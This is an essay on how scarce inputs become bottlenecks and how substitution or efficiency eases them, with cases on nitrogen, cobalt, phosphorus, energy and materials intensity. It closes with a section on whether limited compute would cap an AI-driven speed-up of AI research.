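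The scarcity that helped prompt this invention was mostly forecast, since Chile was still raising its exports. Haber also relied on earlier research into chemical equilibrium that had nothing to do with the price of nitrate. In Hicks's terms, an induced invention rested on autonomous ones. The First World War then cut Germany off from Chile and gave the German government a reason to pay for a rapid expansion of synthetic production. Chilean exports collapsed in the early 1930s, about 35 years after Crookes's warning.

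In their best years, the Chilean mines shipped about 3 million tonnes of nitrate a year, containing roughly half a million tonnes of nitrogen. According to *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary (Brioche, 2026), ammonia plants produced 160 million tonnes of nitrogen in 2025, more than 300 times as much. Mined nitrate now contributes very little. The change came from chemists replacing the source of nitrogen, rather than from farmers using it sparingly or anyone finding a substitute for nitrogen itself, which every crop needs.

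Energy is the new constraint. Even if every ammonia plant matched the best, which use 28 gigajoules per tonne, the output of 2025 would take about 5.4 billion gigajoules, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's energy use. Most US plants get both their energy and their hydrogen from natural gas, and Brioche notes that 57 per cent of US capacity is in three states with large gas reserves. In October 2025 a company shut a complex in Trinidad that made 85,000 tonnes of ammonia a month, mainly because it had lost port access but also because of long-running problems with its gas supply. Ammonia can be made without gas, however. Norwegian factories did so for decades, using hydropower to split hydrogen from water.

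### Cobalt

Many lithium-ion batteries contain cobalt in the cathode, the electrode that takes up lithium as the battery discharges. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) is a cathode material that contains no cobalt. John Goodenough's laboratory at the University of Texas described it in 1997 and recommended it as cheap and non-toxic. The cost of existing cathodes was therefore part of the motive, but electric cars had not yet made cobalt scarce, since Nissan released the first car with a lithium-ion battery that same year.

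According to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026*, LFP accounted for over 55 per cent of the battery capacity that went into electric vehicles in 2025, up from nearly 50 per cent in 2024. It reached that share 28 years after publication.

High cobalt prices cannot explain the last part of that rise. The Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), an industry publication, shows that they fell from mid-2022 to historic lows in early 2025. LFP kept spreading because it was cheaper overall. In 2025 an LFP pack cost over 40 per cent less per unit of energy stored than one with nickel, manganese and cobalt, though some of that gap reflects the simpler packs used for stationary storage. LFP stores less energy for its weight, but manufacturers partly made up for this by packing cells more tightly. A method of saving cobalt would have lost much of its appeal as the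 price fell, but a replacement that is cheaper for other reasons can keep spreading after the shortage ends.

In February 2025 the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines 73 per cent of the world's cobalt, banned exports. The ban was close to a test of whether cobalt was still a bottleneck. The price of cobalt hydroxide, Congo's main cobalt export, rose by over 300 per cent during the year. Yet average battery prices fell by 8 per cent, and the battery capacity going into electric vehicles grew by almost 30 per cent. The IEA attributes the limited effect on costs to LFP and other batteries that need little cobalt. The result somewhat overstates the industry's independence from cobalt, because the Cobalt Institute puts the cobalt available to world markets at 183,000 tonnes, against demand of 276,000, which suggests that users drew heavily on stocks.

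Demand for cobalt also kept growing, by 13 per cent overall and by 25 per cent in electric vehicles. Carmakers who use LFP batteries don't need cobalt for them, but the industry as a whole still needs a lot of it. In the European Union, LFP met only a little over 10 per cent of demand for electric-vehicle batteries. Cobalt is harder to replace in other uses. Ewing (2026), in *Cobalt*, lists nickel alloys and ceramics as possible substitutes in jet engines, but warns that replacing cobalt can worsen performance or raise costs.

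LFP batteries still need lithium, as cobalt-based batteries do. The price of lithium more than doubled in the year to early 2026 but was still about 70 per cent below its 2022 peak. USGS's *Lithium* (2026) lists eight countries where producers significantly expanded capacity in 2025. The more specific new constraint is in manufacturing, because China produces almost all LFP cathode material and has most of the expertise.

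### Phosphorus

LFP batteries also contain phosphorus, for which agriculture has no substitute. All living things use it in their DNA and in the molecule that carries energy around their cells, so plants can't live without it. Chemists can't extract phosphorus from the air, as they did with nitrogen, because the air contains too little of it to be useful.

Nobody has had to solve this problem yet. Jasinski (2026), in *Phosphate Rock*, estimates that the world mined 250 million tonnes in 2025 and has reserves of 73 billion tonnes, 50 billion of them in Morocco. Those reserves would last about 290 years at that rate, and Jasinski sees no imminent shortage. Average US prices have stayed near $100 a tonne since 2022, which gives inventors little reason to save phosphate.

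The figure of 290 years depends on constant use. Jasinski reports a forecast that fertiliser use will grow by about 1.9 per cent a year to 2029. If mining grew at that rate indefinitely, the reserves would last about a century, and the 300 billion tonnes of known resources about 170 years. Such estimates have a poor record, though. Resources for the Future's *A Worst Case Approach to Mineral Availability* disputes an earlier prediction that known potential supplies would run out before 2100, and attributes much of the alarm about depletion to confusion over terms and assumptions.

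There is a limit to how much phosphorus farmers can save, because grain itself contains roughly 3 kilograms per tonne. The fertiliser they used in 2025 contained about 21 million tonnes of phosphorus. If all of it ended up in grain, it would be enough for 7 billion tonnes, a little over twice the world's cereal harvest.

Farming does not destroy phosphorus. If people recovered 90 per cent of it from manure, sewage and food waste each time, every tonne they mined would serve for ten harvests instead of one. Recycling can therefore replace most of the mined rock, though crops still need phosphorus. This would erode the mined phosphate bottleneck, to an extent that depends on how much phosphorus is lost each time.

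### What replacement requires

Three conditions separate the first two cases from the third. We must be able to describe the job without naming the scarce input. Something else must do that job at a cost and quality users accept. And the replacement must be abundant at the scale the job requires.

Whether the first condition holds depends on how broadly one describes the job. In *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2018) note that a coal-fired power station can't replace coal without huge investment, whereas the electricity sector can switch to renewables. An elasticity measured at individual plants would miss this. They also find most published estimates for natural resources unreliable, which makes them a poor guide to which inputs people could replace. A broader description of the job allowed a substitute for Chilean nitrate, because crops need nitrogen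 from some source, but it allows none for phosphorus, because every food crop contains the element itself. Even H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg made an exception for phosphorus in their 1976 article "The Age of Substitutability", which Ayres cites for the optimistic view in *On the Practical Limits of Substitution*. In AI research, the equivalent question is whether anything other than an experiment can show that an idea works.

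Jet engines show why the second condition is separate. Engine makers can describe the job without mentioning cobalt, but the alternatives may not do it as well.

The third condition is the strictest. Neumayer (2000), in *Scarce or Abundant?*, argues that replacement solves the problem only if the new resource is itself close to inexhaustible. Suppose the dye works finds a way to dye with a gas, and can get enough gas each year for 15 units of cloth. Together with the 10 units that the river allows, it can make 25 units a year, but the supply of its resources still limits its output.

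### Where the constraint goes

Replacing an input always leaves a process dependent on something else, because every process needs some input. Dependence on nitrate gave way to dependence on gas, and dependence on cobalt to dependence on lithium and Chinese factories. The new dependence matters when it would keep output below what people want. Doubling the world's ammonia production would take roughly another 1 per cent of the world's energy, so for nitrogen alone, the move from Chilean nitrate to energy comes close to removing the bottleneck.

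How quickly people can expand the supply of the new input also matters. In October 2025 China announced export controls covering cathode materials, then paused them for a year. A carmaker that depends on those materials could be in serious trouble for several years, since the IEA expects that building up production elsewhere will take substantial investment. But other countries can build factories, which isn't possible with cobalt deposits. The concentration of production in China therefore limits who can make batteries this decade, but we can't infer much from it about how many the world could eventually make.

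The sceptic has a stronger case when many replacements depend on the same input. Making ammonia, distilling seawater, recycling and mining poorer ores all take energy. Neumayer calls energy the only real limiting factor in the long run, because with enough of it people can always extract other materials from the earth's crust. That assumes the cost of poorer ores does not rise too steeply. He also knew of no serious study that had worked out whether a backstop energy technology could make up for the depletion of other resources on a large scale.

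If he is right, replacement turns many bottlenecks into one, energy, and the small demands on it add up. Neumayer notes that, strictly speaking, energy has no backstop, because even the supply of sunlight is finite. But that supply is about a thousand times the energy the world uses. An economy whose energy use grew by 2 per cent a year would reach that limit in about 350 years. After that, it could produce more only by using energy more efficiently.

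## What the long-run record of energy and materials intensity shows

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of output, usually measured in joules per dollar of inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP). Materials intensity is the same ratio for tonnes of ore, sand, timber, crops and fuel. Both are input requirements for a whole economy. If the supply of energy were fixed, output could grow only as fast as energy intensity fell.

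Economists call the separation of output from resource use decoupling. It is relative when resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute when resource use falls while output grows. Absolute decoupling requires intensity, the amount of resources used per unit of output, to fall faster than output rises. The world is close to that threshold in 2026, after the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz cut oil and gas supplies. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects output to grow by about 3 per cent, energy intensity to fall by nearly 3 per cent, and total energy use to stay flat, according to the Hungarian news report *Sorsfordító lehet az olaj- és gázársokk, véget érhet az energiapazarlás kora* (Portfolio, 2026).

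### Energy per unit of output

In most years the decline has been slower. The table combines several sources that cover different sets of countries, so small differences between rows mean little. An intensity that falls by r per cent a year halves in about 69/r years.

| Period | Annual fall in world energy intensity | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–2010 | 1.07% | 64 years |
| 1990–2010 | 1.2% | 57 years |
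| 2010–2019 | about 2% | 34 years |
| 2019–2025 | 1.3% | 53 years |
| 2025 | about 2% | 34 years |
| 2026 (forecast) | nearly 3% | 23 years |

The first row comes from *Energy and Economic Growth* (Csereklyei, Rubio-Varas and Stern, 2016), which covers 99 countries and whose 2014 working-paper version gives the detailed rates. The second comes from ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency*, a chapter of the United Nations' progress tracking on energy. The rates for 2010–2019 and 2019–2025 come from the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025*, and the last two rates are newer IEA estimates reported by Portfolio.

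World averages give large economies more weight. Csereklyei and colleagues found that energy intensity in the typical country fell by only 0.40 per cent a year, a rate that would take 173 years to halve it. The world figure fell faster mainly because intensity dropped in most developed countries, in China from 1979, and in India from 1991.

They also found a stable relationship between energy use and income. At any time between 1971 and 2010, a country with 1 per cent more income per person used about 0.7 per cent more energy per person. Doubling income therefore raises energy use per person by about 62 per cent and lowers energy intensity by about 19 per cent. Halving intensity takes a tenfold rise in income. Energy use at a given income did not fall significantly over the four decades, so the world's intensity fell mostly because countries got richer. Where income did not grow, intensity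 tended to rise slightly.

An economy with a fixed energy supply could not grow by moving along that curve. But the curve describes countries that could mostly buy more energy when they wanted it, and some countries moved off it. Britain's energy use per person stayed roughly flat from 1971 to 2010 while its income grew, and it went from using a lot of energy for its income to using little. In the United States, energy use per person fell by 0.24 per cent a year.

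The longest evidence concerns energy's share of cost, which Csereklyei and colleagues could trace back to 1800 for only two places. By 2009 it had fallen from about 35 per cent to 11 per cent in Sweden, and from as much as 23 per cent to 8 per cent in England and Wales. In Sweden the price of energy relative to output stayed fairly constant over those two centuries, so most of the fall must reflect a decline in energy used per unit of output, of roughly 0.55 per cent a year, rather than cheaper energy. This is the pattern to expect from successful erosion of a bottleneck if the elasticity of substitution is below one, although two countries are a small sample.

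Faster improvement in expensive years also fits induced innovation, but much of it may not come from invention. Infobae's *La eficiencia energética se acelera este año* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on the same IEA study, reports an improvement of about 2.5 per cent in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up fuel prices. By 2024 it had fallen to about 1 per cent. In 2026, households in the worst-affected regions are travelling less because fuel is scarce or expensive. Rinnovabili's *Efficienza energetica 2026* notes that the IEA does not count all of this year's fall in intensity as a real efficiency gain. A driver who cancels a trip saves fuel without any new technique, and may take the trip next year.

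### Other reasons the ratio moves

A changing mix of products may account for part of the fall in energy intensity, as it may for American energy saving after 1973. Csereklyei and colleagues report that existing studies attribute more of the worldwide decline to technical change within industries than to broad shifts between industries.

The move to services may matter less than people often assume. The economic historian Astrid Kander examined Sweden from 1800 to 1980 and found that services can grow as a share of GDP without industrial production falling. Their share grows partly because their productivity rises slowly, which makes them more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

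Relocation is a bigger problem for national figures. If Britain closes a steelworks and imports the steel, its energy intensity falls and the exporting country's rises. World totals include both countries, so they are better evidence of whether techniques have improved. They can still mislead when production moves to countries with less efficient plants, because the world average then rises even though no plant has become less efficient.

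A joule of electricity is also more useful than a joule of coal. An electric car uses about a third of the energy of a petrol car, and a heat pump uses a third to a fifth of the energy of a fossil-fuel boiler. Switching to electricity therefore does reduce the energy a household uses for the same service, but part of the measured improvement comes from accounting. International statistics usually count a unit of electricity from wind or sunlight as one unit of primary energy, while a coal plant burns about two and a half units of coal to make one. Replacing the coal plant with wind turbines cuts measured energy use by about 60 per cent per unit of electricity, even if every lamp and motor stays the same. This reduction comes from replacing an input, and it can happen only once for each coal plant.

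### Materials per unit of output

In the 1970s Wilfred Malenbaum plotted materials use per dollar of GDP and found curves shaped like an upside-down U. Intensity rose as a country industrialised, peaked at an income that was roughly the same across countries for a given material, and then fell. Countries that industrialised later had lower peaks. *A Simple Extension of Dematerialization Theory* (Magee and Devezas, 2016) treats these two patterns as the starting point of the field. The patterns are encouraging because latecomers seem to skip some of the wasteful stages, but intensity is a ratio, so they don't show what happened to total use.

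World extraction of materials rose from about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 107 billion in 2024, or more than 2 per cent a year, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*. World output grew roughly fivefold over a similar period, so materials used per unit of output fell by a little under a third. That is a fall of about 0.6 per cent a year, and at that rate materials per unit of output would take about 110 years to halve.

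Most of that decline came before 2000. The 2019 edition of the same UN report found that the world's output per tonne of material stopped improving around then because production was shifting from economies that used materials sparingly to ones that used more, above all in Asia. China was building cities, and their buildings and roads took a lot of material. The stall is therefore weak evidence about whether engineers were running out of ways to save materials.

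Total tonnage is also a crude measure. Sand, gravel, clay and stone make up about half of all extraction, so the total closely follows construction and would hardly change if the world stopped using cobalt. A bottleneck usually involves one input, so time series for individual materials are more useful.

### Better techniques and rising use

Magee and Devezas looked for single materials whose total use had fallen as technology improved. Their approach sets the speed of improvement against the growth in demand. Let k be the annual improvement in what a kilogram of material can do, and suppose that the price of the service falls at the same rate. Then, approximately,

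growth in material use = population growth + income elasticity × growth in income per person + price elasticity × k − k.

The income elasticity is the percentage rise in demand when income rises by 1 per cent, and the price elasticity is the percentage rise in demand when the price falls by 1 per cent. The last term is the saving. The term before it is the rebound, which is the extra demand the saving causes by making the service cheaper. The table assumes population growth of 1 per cent, income growth of 2 per cent and an income elasticity of one.

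| Annual improvement (k) | Price elasticity 0.3 | Price elasticity 0.7 | Price elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5% | +1.5% | +3% |
| 10% | −4% | 0% | +3% |
| 20% | −11% | −3% | +3% |

In the last column, demand grows as fast as technology improves, so no rate of improvement can reduce material use. When price elasticity is above one, faster improvement increases material use. William Stanley Jevons described this effect for coal in 1865, and economists call it the Jevons paradox, or backfire.

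Magee and Devezas examined 57 cases and found that in each one, the combination of improvement and demand ruled out a fall in total use. MIT's *Study: Technological progress alone won't stem resource use* reports that the cases ranged from ammonia, polyester and styrene to transistors, laser diodes and wind power. Even in computing, where technology improved extremely fast, use grew faster. In later work, they found six materials whose use had fallen, most of them toxic, such as asbestos and thallium.

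Those exceptions are poor examples of scarcity-driven invention. Governments restricted asbestos because it kills people, and wool declined mainly because synthetic fibres took over much of its market. Most bottlenecks that disappeared did so because one technology replaced another. The analysis by Magee and Devezas leaves out such replacement, so its result is evidence only about saving materials.

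Jeffrey Dahmus's *Can Efficiency Improvements Reduce Resource Consumption?* (2014) examines the history of ten activities: making pig iron, aluminium and nitrogen fertiliser, generating electricity from coal, oil and gas, rail freight, air travel, driving, and household refrigeration. Over the long run, resource use rose in all ten because output grew faster than efficiency. In a few of them, efficiency grew as fast as output or faster for about a decade, which Dahmus attributes to efficiency mandates, price pressure and upheaval in the industry. This supports the idea that incentives matter and suggests that savings slow once the pressure eases.

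Rebound is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reduce pollution, but at a bottleneck it means that savings go into more output. The owner of the dye works wants more cloth, so every saving goes into making it, water use stays the same, and the rebound is complete. Rising total use in the 57 cases and the ten activities therefore doesn't show that invention failed to raise the limit on output. Since total use rose, though, supplies must have been growing too, so none of these cases tests what happens when the supply of an input is truly fixed.

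According to Portfolio, the world's energy intensity has fallen by 50 per cent since the first oil crisis, while GDP has grown fivefold, so energy use must have grown about 2.5-fold. If supply had stayed at its 1973 level and intensity had followed the same path, output would only have doubled. Scarcity would presumably have made people save energy faster, but we can't tell how much faster from a period in which supply kept growing.

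### Falling use in rich countries

Optimists point to absolute declines in rich countries. In *The Return of Nature* (2015), Jesse Ausubel looked at American use of 100 commodities since 1900 and found that 36 had peaked in absolute terms, another 53 had peaked relative to the size of the economy, and only 11 were still growing faster than the economy. The 36 matter most for the theory of bottlenecks, because if the use of a material falls while people can buy as much of it as they like, its supply is not what limits output.

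The main objection is that such figures leave out much of what people consume. They count a tonne of imported steel as American use, but not the steel in an imported car. A material footprint corrects for this by counting all the raw materials extracted worldwide to supply a country's final purchases. *The Material Footprint of Nations* (Wiedmann et al., 2015) found that much of the apparent decoupling in rich countries shrank or disappeared when measured this way. Across countries, a 10 per cent higher GDP went with a footprint about 6 per cent larger.

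The EEB's *Decoupling Debunked*, a review published by a federation of European environmental groups, finds no evidence of absolute, permanent, global, large and fast enough decoupling of growth from materials, energy or several kinds of pollution. This standard is demanding because a case must meet all five criteria, and "fast enough" means fast enough to meet environmental targets. An economy could fail it even if energy-saving technology raised output from a fixed supply every year. Even the Breakthrough Institute's *How Much Does Material Consumption Matter for the Environment?*, which argues that tonnage is a poor guide to environmental harm, accepts that the world is far from "peak stuff".

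The footprint objection is strong against national totals but weaker against particular materials such as asbestos, because Americans have not replaced their old asbestos use with equally large imports of it inside other products. So some of Ausubel's 36 declines are probably real, but each needs checking separately, and in many of them another material replaced the one that declined. World extraction more than tripled over the same period.

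### Would a floor show up in the data?

As the dye works example showed, a steady decline cannot rule out a floor. Evidence of a floor would be a slowdown in the decline as processes approach their minimum. World energy intensity shows no lasting slowdown, since its annual decline sped up after 2010, slowed after 2019 and has sped up again.

But we shouldn't expect to see a slowdown yet. Cullen's estimates of the potential for saving energy combine to about a 34-fold reduction. If that is the true floor for the economy, and the part of energy intensity above the floor falls by a constant 1.3 per cent a year, then the annual decline in intensity would have slowed from about 1.28 to 1.26 per cent while intensity halved from its 1973 level. The rate of decline often changes by fifty times as much from one year to the next.

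Average efficiency is also well below the best available. Many appliances on sale are only half as efficient as the best models, according to the IEA. The efficiency of the best light bulbs has doubled in 15 years, while minimum standards have risen by only 30 per cent. Even if invention stopped today, energy intensity could keep falling for decades as people replaced old equipment with better models.

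Industry's energy intensity fell by almost 2 per cent a year in the 2010s but by less than 0.5 per cent a year after 2019. That slowdown looks more like an economy near its limits, but the IEA attributes it to a worldwide shift towards more energy-intensive industry rather than to industry running out of ways to save energy. The 2026 figure may overstate progress, because the crisis has hit energy-intensive factories hardest and so shifted output away from them.

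Looking at a single process, such as aluminium smelting, avoids most of these complications, because a kilogram of aluminium is the same product every year. Smelters used about 50 kWh of electricity per kilogram in the 1890s. According to industry figures, the world average was about 17 kWh in 1980, 15.4 in 2000 and 14.1 in the early 2020s. The annual decline slowed from about 1.2 per cent before 1980 to 0.5 per cent in the next two decades and 0.4 per cent since. Over roughly the last 25 years, the energy intensity of the world economy fell more than three times as fast as smelters' electricity use per kilogram.

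The theoretical minimum of 6.0 kWh does not fully explain the slowdown. If it were the only obstacle, the gap between actual energy use and the minimum might have kept closing at a steady rate, but that rate fell by more than half, from about 1.6 per cent a year before 1980 to 0.7 per cent since 2000. Either research was yielding less, or smelters had less reason to pay for it.

A floor of 12.5 kWh, the level of today's best smelters, fits much better. The gap between the world average and that level shrank by 2.2 to 2.7 per cent a year in all three periods. But the fit rests on four approximate figures and may be a coincidence. An average also approaches best practice as companies close old plants. The world average should fall to about 13.5 kWh by 2040 if 12.5 is a lasting floor, or to about 13.1 if the recent decline of 0.4 per cent a year continues.

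## Compute as a bottleneck in AI research

Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it gets better at predicting text or completing tasks. The industry calls the computation this takes "compute", and a better algorithm can reach the same performance with far less of it. Researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new idea will help, so they train one system with the idea and one without it, and compare the two. An idea that helps a small system may not help a large one, so promising ideas need further tests on larger systems.

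Most of laboratories' research and development compute goes to work of this kind. The analyst Josh You estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute on the final training runs behind its products and 90 per cent on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite that figure, list two estimates from 2026 with similar ratios, one for Chinese companies and one for OLMo 3, a family of open models. In the OpenAI estimate, "experiments" means all training that did not directly produce a released model, so it includes more than tests of new ideas.

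The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, so the record for compute, like the one for energy, comes from a period of growing supply. If AI systems took over the thinking work of research, a laboratory could have the equivalent of millions of researchers within months, while new chip factories and power stations take years to build. Research compute would be nearly fixed during that time, and it might limit the pace of progress however many automated researchers were at work.

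### How low the ceiling might be

In Forethought's research note, Tom Davidson expresses this argument with the CES formula. Thinking work grows, compute stays fixed, and output is the pace at which AI software improves. The ceiling therefore limits that pace, so AI would keep improving, but never more than a certain number of times faster than today.

The table gives the pace as a multiple of today's, with equal weights on the two inputs.

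| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value within this range matters little until thinking work has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold is on the high side, because the two rows already differ by a factor of three when thinking work has grown 1,000-fold.

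As at the dye works, the ceilings also depend on the assumption of equal weights, here for compute and researchers. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up between 59 and 75 per cent of research spending. If compute's weight is two thirds instead of one half, the ceilings fall from about 6 to 2.8 and from about 32 to 7.6. With that weight, a thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress only tenfold, even at ρ = 0.

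Davidson wrote his note partly in reply to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Erdil and Barnett had earlier estimated that if researchers' effort were the only input, there were roughly even odds that AI could keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. They now think that assumption is probably wrong, because research also needs data from experiments. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7, and they argue that with a similar elasticity in AI research, any acceleration would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

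Davidson could not trace the last step, and his own figure of 6 is a reconstruction. Diminishing returns offer one way to connect the two. Suppose unlimited researchers arrived at once and the pace jumped to 5.7 times today's. If each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given effort produces (b = 1 in the law from the section on diminishing returns), the pace would return to today's level once efficiency had risen 5.7-fold. A b of about 1 also fits the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled each year.

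Epoch AI's other evidence is more specific to AI but no stronger. Among the software fields Erdil and Barnett examined, AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute helps, though they acknowledge that it doesn't show how much research depends on it. They also point out that decades of better programming tools never made research speed up sharply.

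That last argument is now dated, because AI systems do much more of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Erdil and Barnett call their own evidence low-quality, and they consider a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed hardware unlikely by default but don't rule it out.

### Davidson's replies

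Most published elasticities are short-run figures, and Jones's argument implies higher ones over longer periods. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, so the low short-run elasticity would hardly matter. But some of that reorganisation would take compute. For example, a laboratory that wants to rely on small experiments first has to check that they predict the results of large ones, and faster thinking does not shorten the large runs.

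The estimates also come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. This is as good a reason to distrust a forecast with no ceiling as it is to distrust a ceiling of 6.

Economists' figures measure the number of workers but not their ability. In a survey that Forethought reports, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers matched its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. The lowest ceiling in the table allows about the same speedup from an unlimited number of researchers, so if the guess is roughly right, that ceiling is probably too low. However, this estimate rests on eight people's guesses about a company that has never existed.

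Davidson's preferred range for ρ rests largely on a judgement of the same kind. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, so he chooses values of ρ that give a higher maximum. The formula then adds little, because he picked ρ to match the maximum he already found plausible. He accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the maximum is low.

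Davidson also suggests that laboratories would take whichever route to better AI needs the least compute, such as improving the software around an existing model. On this view, compute is a bottleneck only if every worthwhile route needs a lot of it. At the extreme, enough automated researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson recognises that this would not remove the bottleneck in practice. Automated researchers also run on chips themselves.

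His most important reply is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment uses. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly notes that past algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

### What counts as an experiment

Suppose a laboratory has 900 units of compute for experiments, and its largest training run takes 100 units. An experiment one hundredth that size takes 1 unit, so the laboratory can run 900 of them. Researchers then find algorithms that reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute. Experiments at the old level of performance now take 0.1 units each, so the laboratory can run 9,000. In the terms used for the dye works, invention has raised the multiplier on the scarce input tenfold.

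If this is the right way to count, the elasticity no longer matters. Doubling software efficiency doubles both inputs, the number of automated researchers and the number of experiments, so research effort also doubles. By the law of diminishing returns, progress then accelerates whenever b is below 1, even if neither input can replace the other.

But the laboratory will probably use the better algorithms to make its largest system more capable, not to make the training run smaller, so that run will still take 100 units. If an experiment has to be at least a hundredth of the size of that run to be informative, each one still takes 1 unit, and the laboratory can still run only 900, even though researchers have raised the multiplier on training compute.

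Davidson answers that such near-frontier experiments have already become scarcer without slowing progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures consistent with the growing scarcity. The compute used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the recent 3.3-fold annual growth in the stock of chips. At those rates, the number of runs the world's chips can support at a given fraction of the largest run's compute falls by between a sixth and a third each year.

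The second half is weaker, because other things changed too. The number of researchers grew quickly, which may have made up for fewer experiments per idea. Hardware also grew. As Davidson concedes elsewhere, researchers may have been making the easy discoveries that each new scale made possible, and a fixed stock of chips would end that.

There is some evidence that gains in AI efficiency depend heavily on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, their results account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed only a factor of about 2.6. Steady progress while hardware was growing rapidly is therefore a poor guide to progress without that growth.

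Taking all this together, Forethought puts the chance of a fast software-only acceleration at 10 to 40 per cent. Davidson defines this as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

### The same laboratories, opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they compared each laboratory's research compute per employee with the price of an employee relative to the price of compute.

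They ran the comparison once with compute as the input and once with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they measured as research compute divided by training compute. The table shows their main result and three of their checks.

| Data | Elasticity with compute as the input | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
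| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Researchers seem able to replace the input easily when it is compute, so there is no ceiling, but they seem unable to replace it at all when it is experiments. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but the main estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If the elasticity were below one, that share would have shrunk. But the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share on experiments, as firms do when an essential input becomes more expensive.

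In one of the checks, which calculates compute prices differently, the elasticity for compute falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below one implies a ceiling, which with equal weights is about 325 times today's pace. A ceiling that high would matter little for a long time, but the result shows how easily the estimate in the first column can change from implying no ceiling to implying one.

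The second column has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with You's estimate that experiments took nine times as much compute as final runs. The error would not affect the elasticity unless the true ratio changed over time.

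A constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in Whitfill and Wu's data. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation they estimate, and it cancels. The estimate therefore depends only on whether laboratories had fewer employees when staff were expensive relative to compute, at a given level of training compute. They did not, so the estimated elasticity is near zero, but it contains no information about how laboratories traded experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

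Their reasoning still helps show where the dispute lies. They include a factor for how much researchers can learn from experiments smaller than the largest run. If a test at one thousandth of the size predicts the full-scale result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. A constant factor raises the ceiling without removing it, but if automated researchers could keep increasing the factor, the ceiling would keep rising too.

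### No ceiling, but no acceleration either

An elasticity of exactly one removes the ceiling, but progress on fixed compute may still slow down. Ho and Whitfill measure the returns to research by how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI supplies the effort, each improvement leads to a bigger one when returns are above one, and the process dies out when they are below one. When they measure effort by published papers, their central estimates are above one for image recognition, game-playing AI and language models, but the uncertainty is wide.

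When they instead use the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, they estimate returns of about 0.96. With compute fixed and an elasticity of one, only thinking work, which makes up a third of research effort, can grow. This cuts the returns by a factor of three and brings all their estimates below one. The calculation assumes that better algorithms do not reduce the compute needed for useful experiments, so it depends on the same unsettled question as the others.

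*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similarly borderline result without assuming a shortage of experiments. Karthik Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but leaves out experimental compute. In the model, acceleration can sustain itself only if AI both takes over research tasks and becomes cheaper to run quickly enough. The second condition is the more likely obstacle, with estimated returns of 1.07 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

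Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he does not regard that figure as a probability. He measures research effort by staff numbers alone. With Ho and Whitfill's measure, which also includes compute, a faster-growing input, the returns drop from 1.07 to about 0.8. The 49 per cent is therefore probably too high if research compute is scarce.

Cunningham and colleagues say existing evidence is inconclusive about how well labour can replace experimental compute. Most of the information they say would help is available only to the companies. Outsiders do not know what share of research budgets goes to experiments, what kinds of experiments these are, or how much companies spend on running AI workers. They also do not know whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this point.

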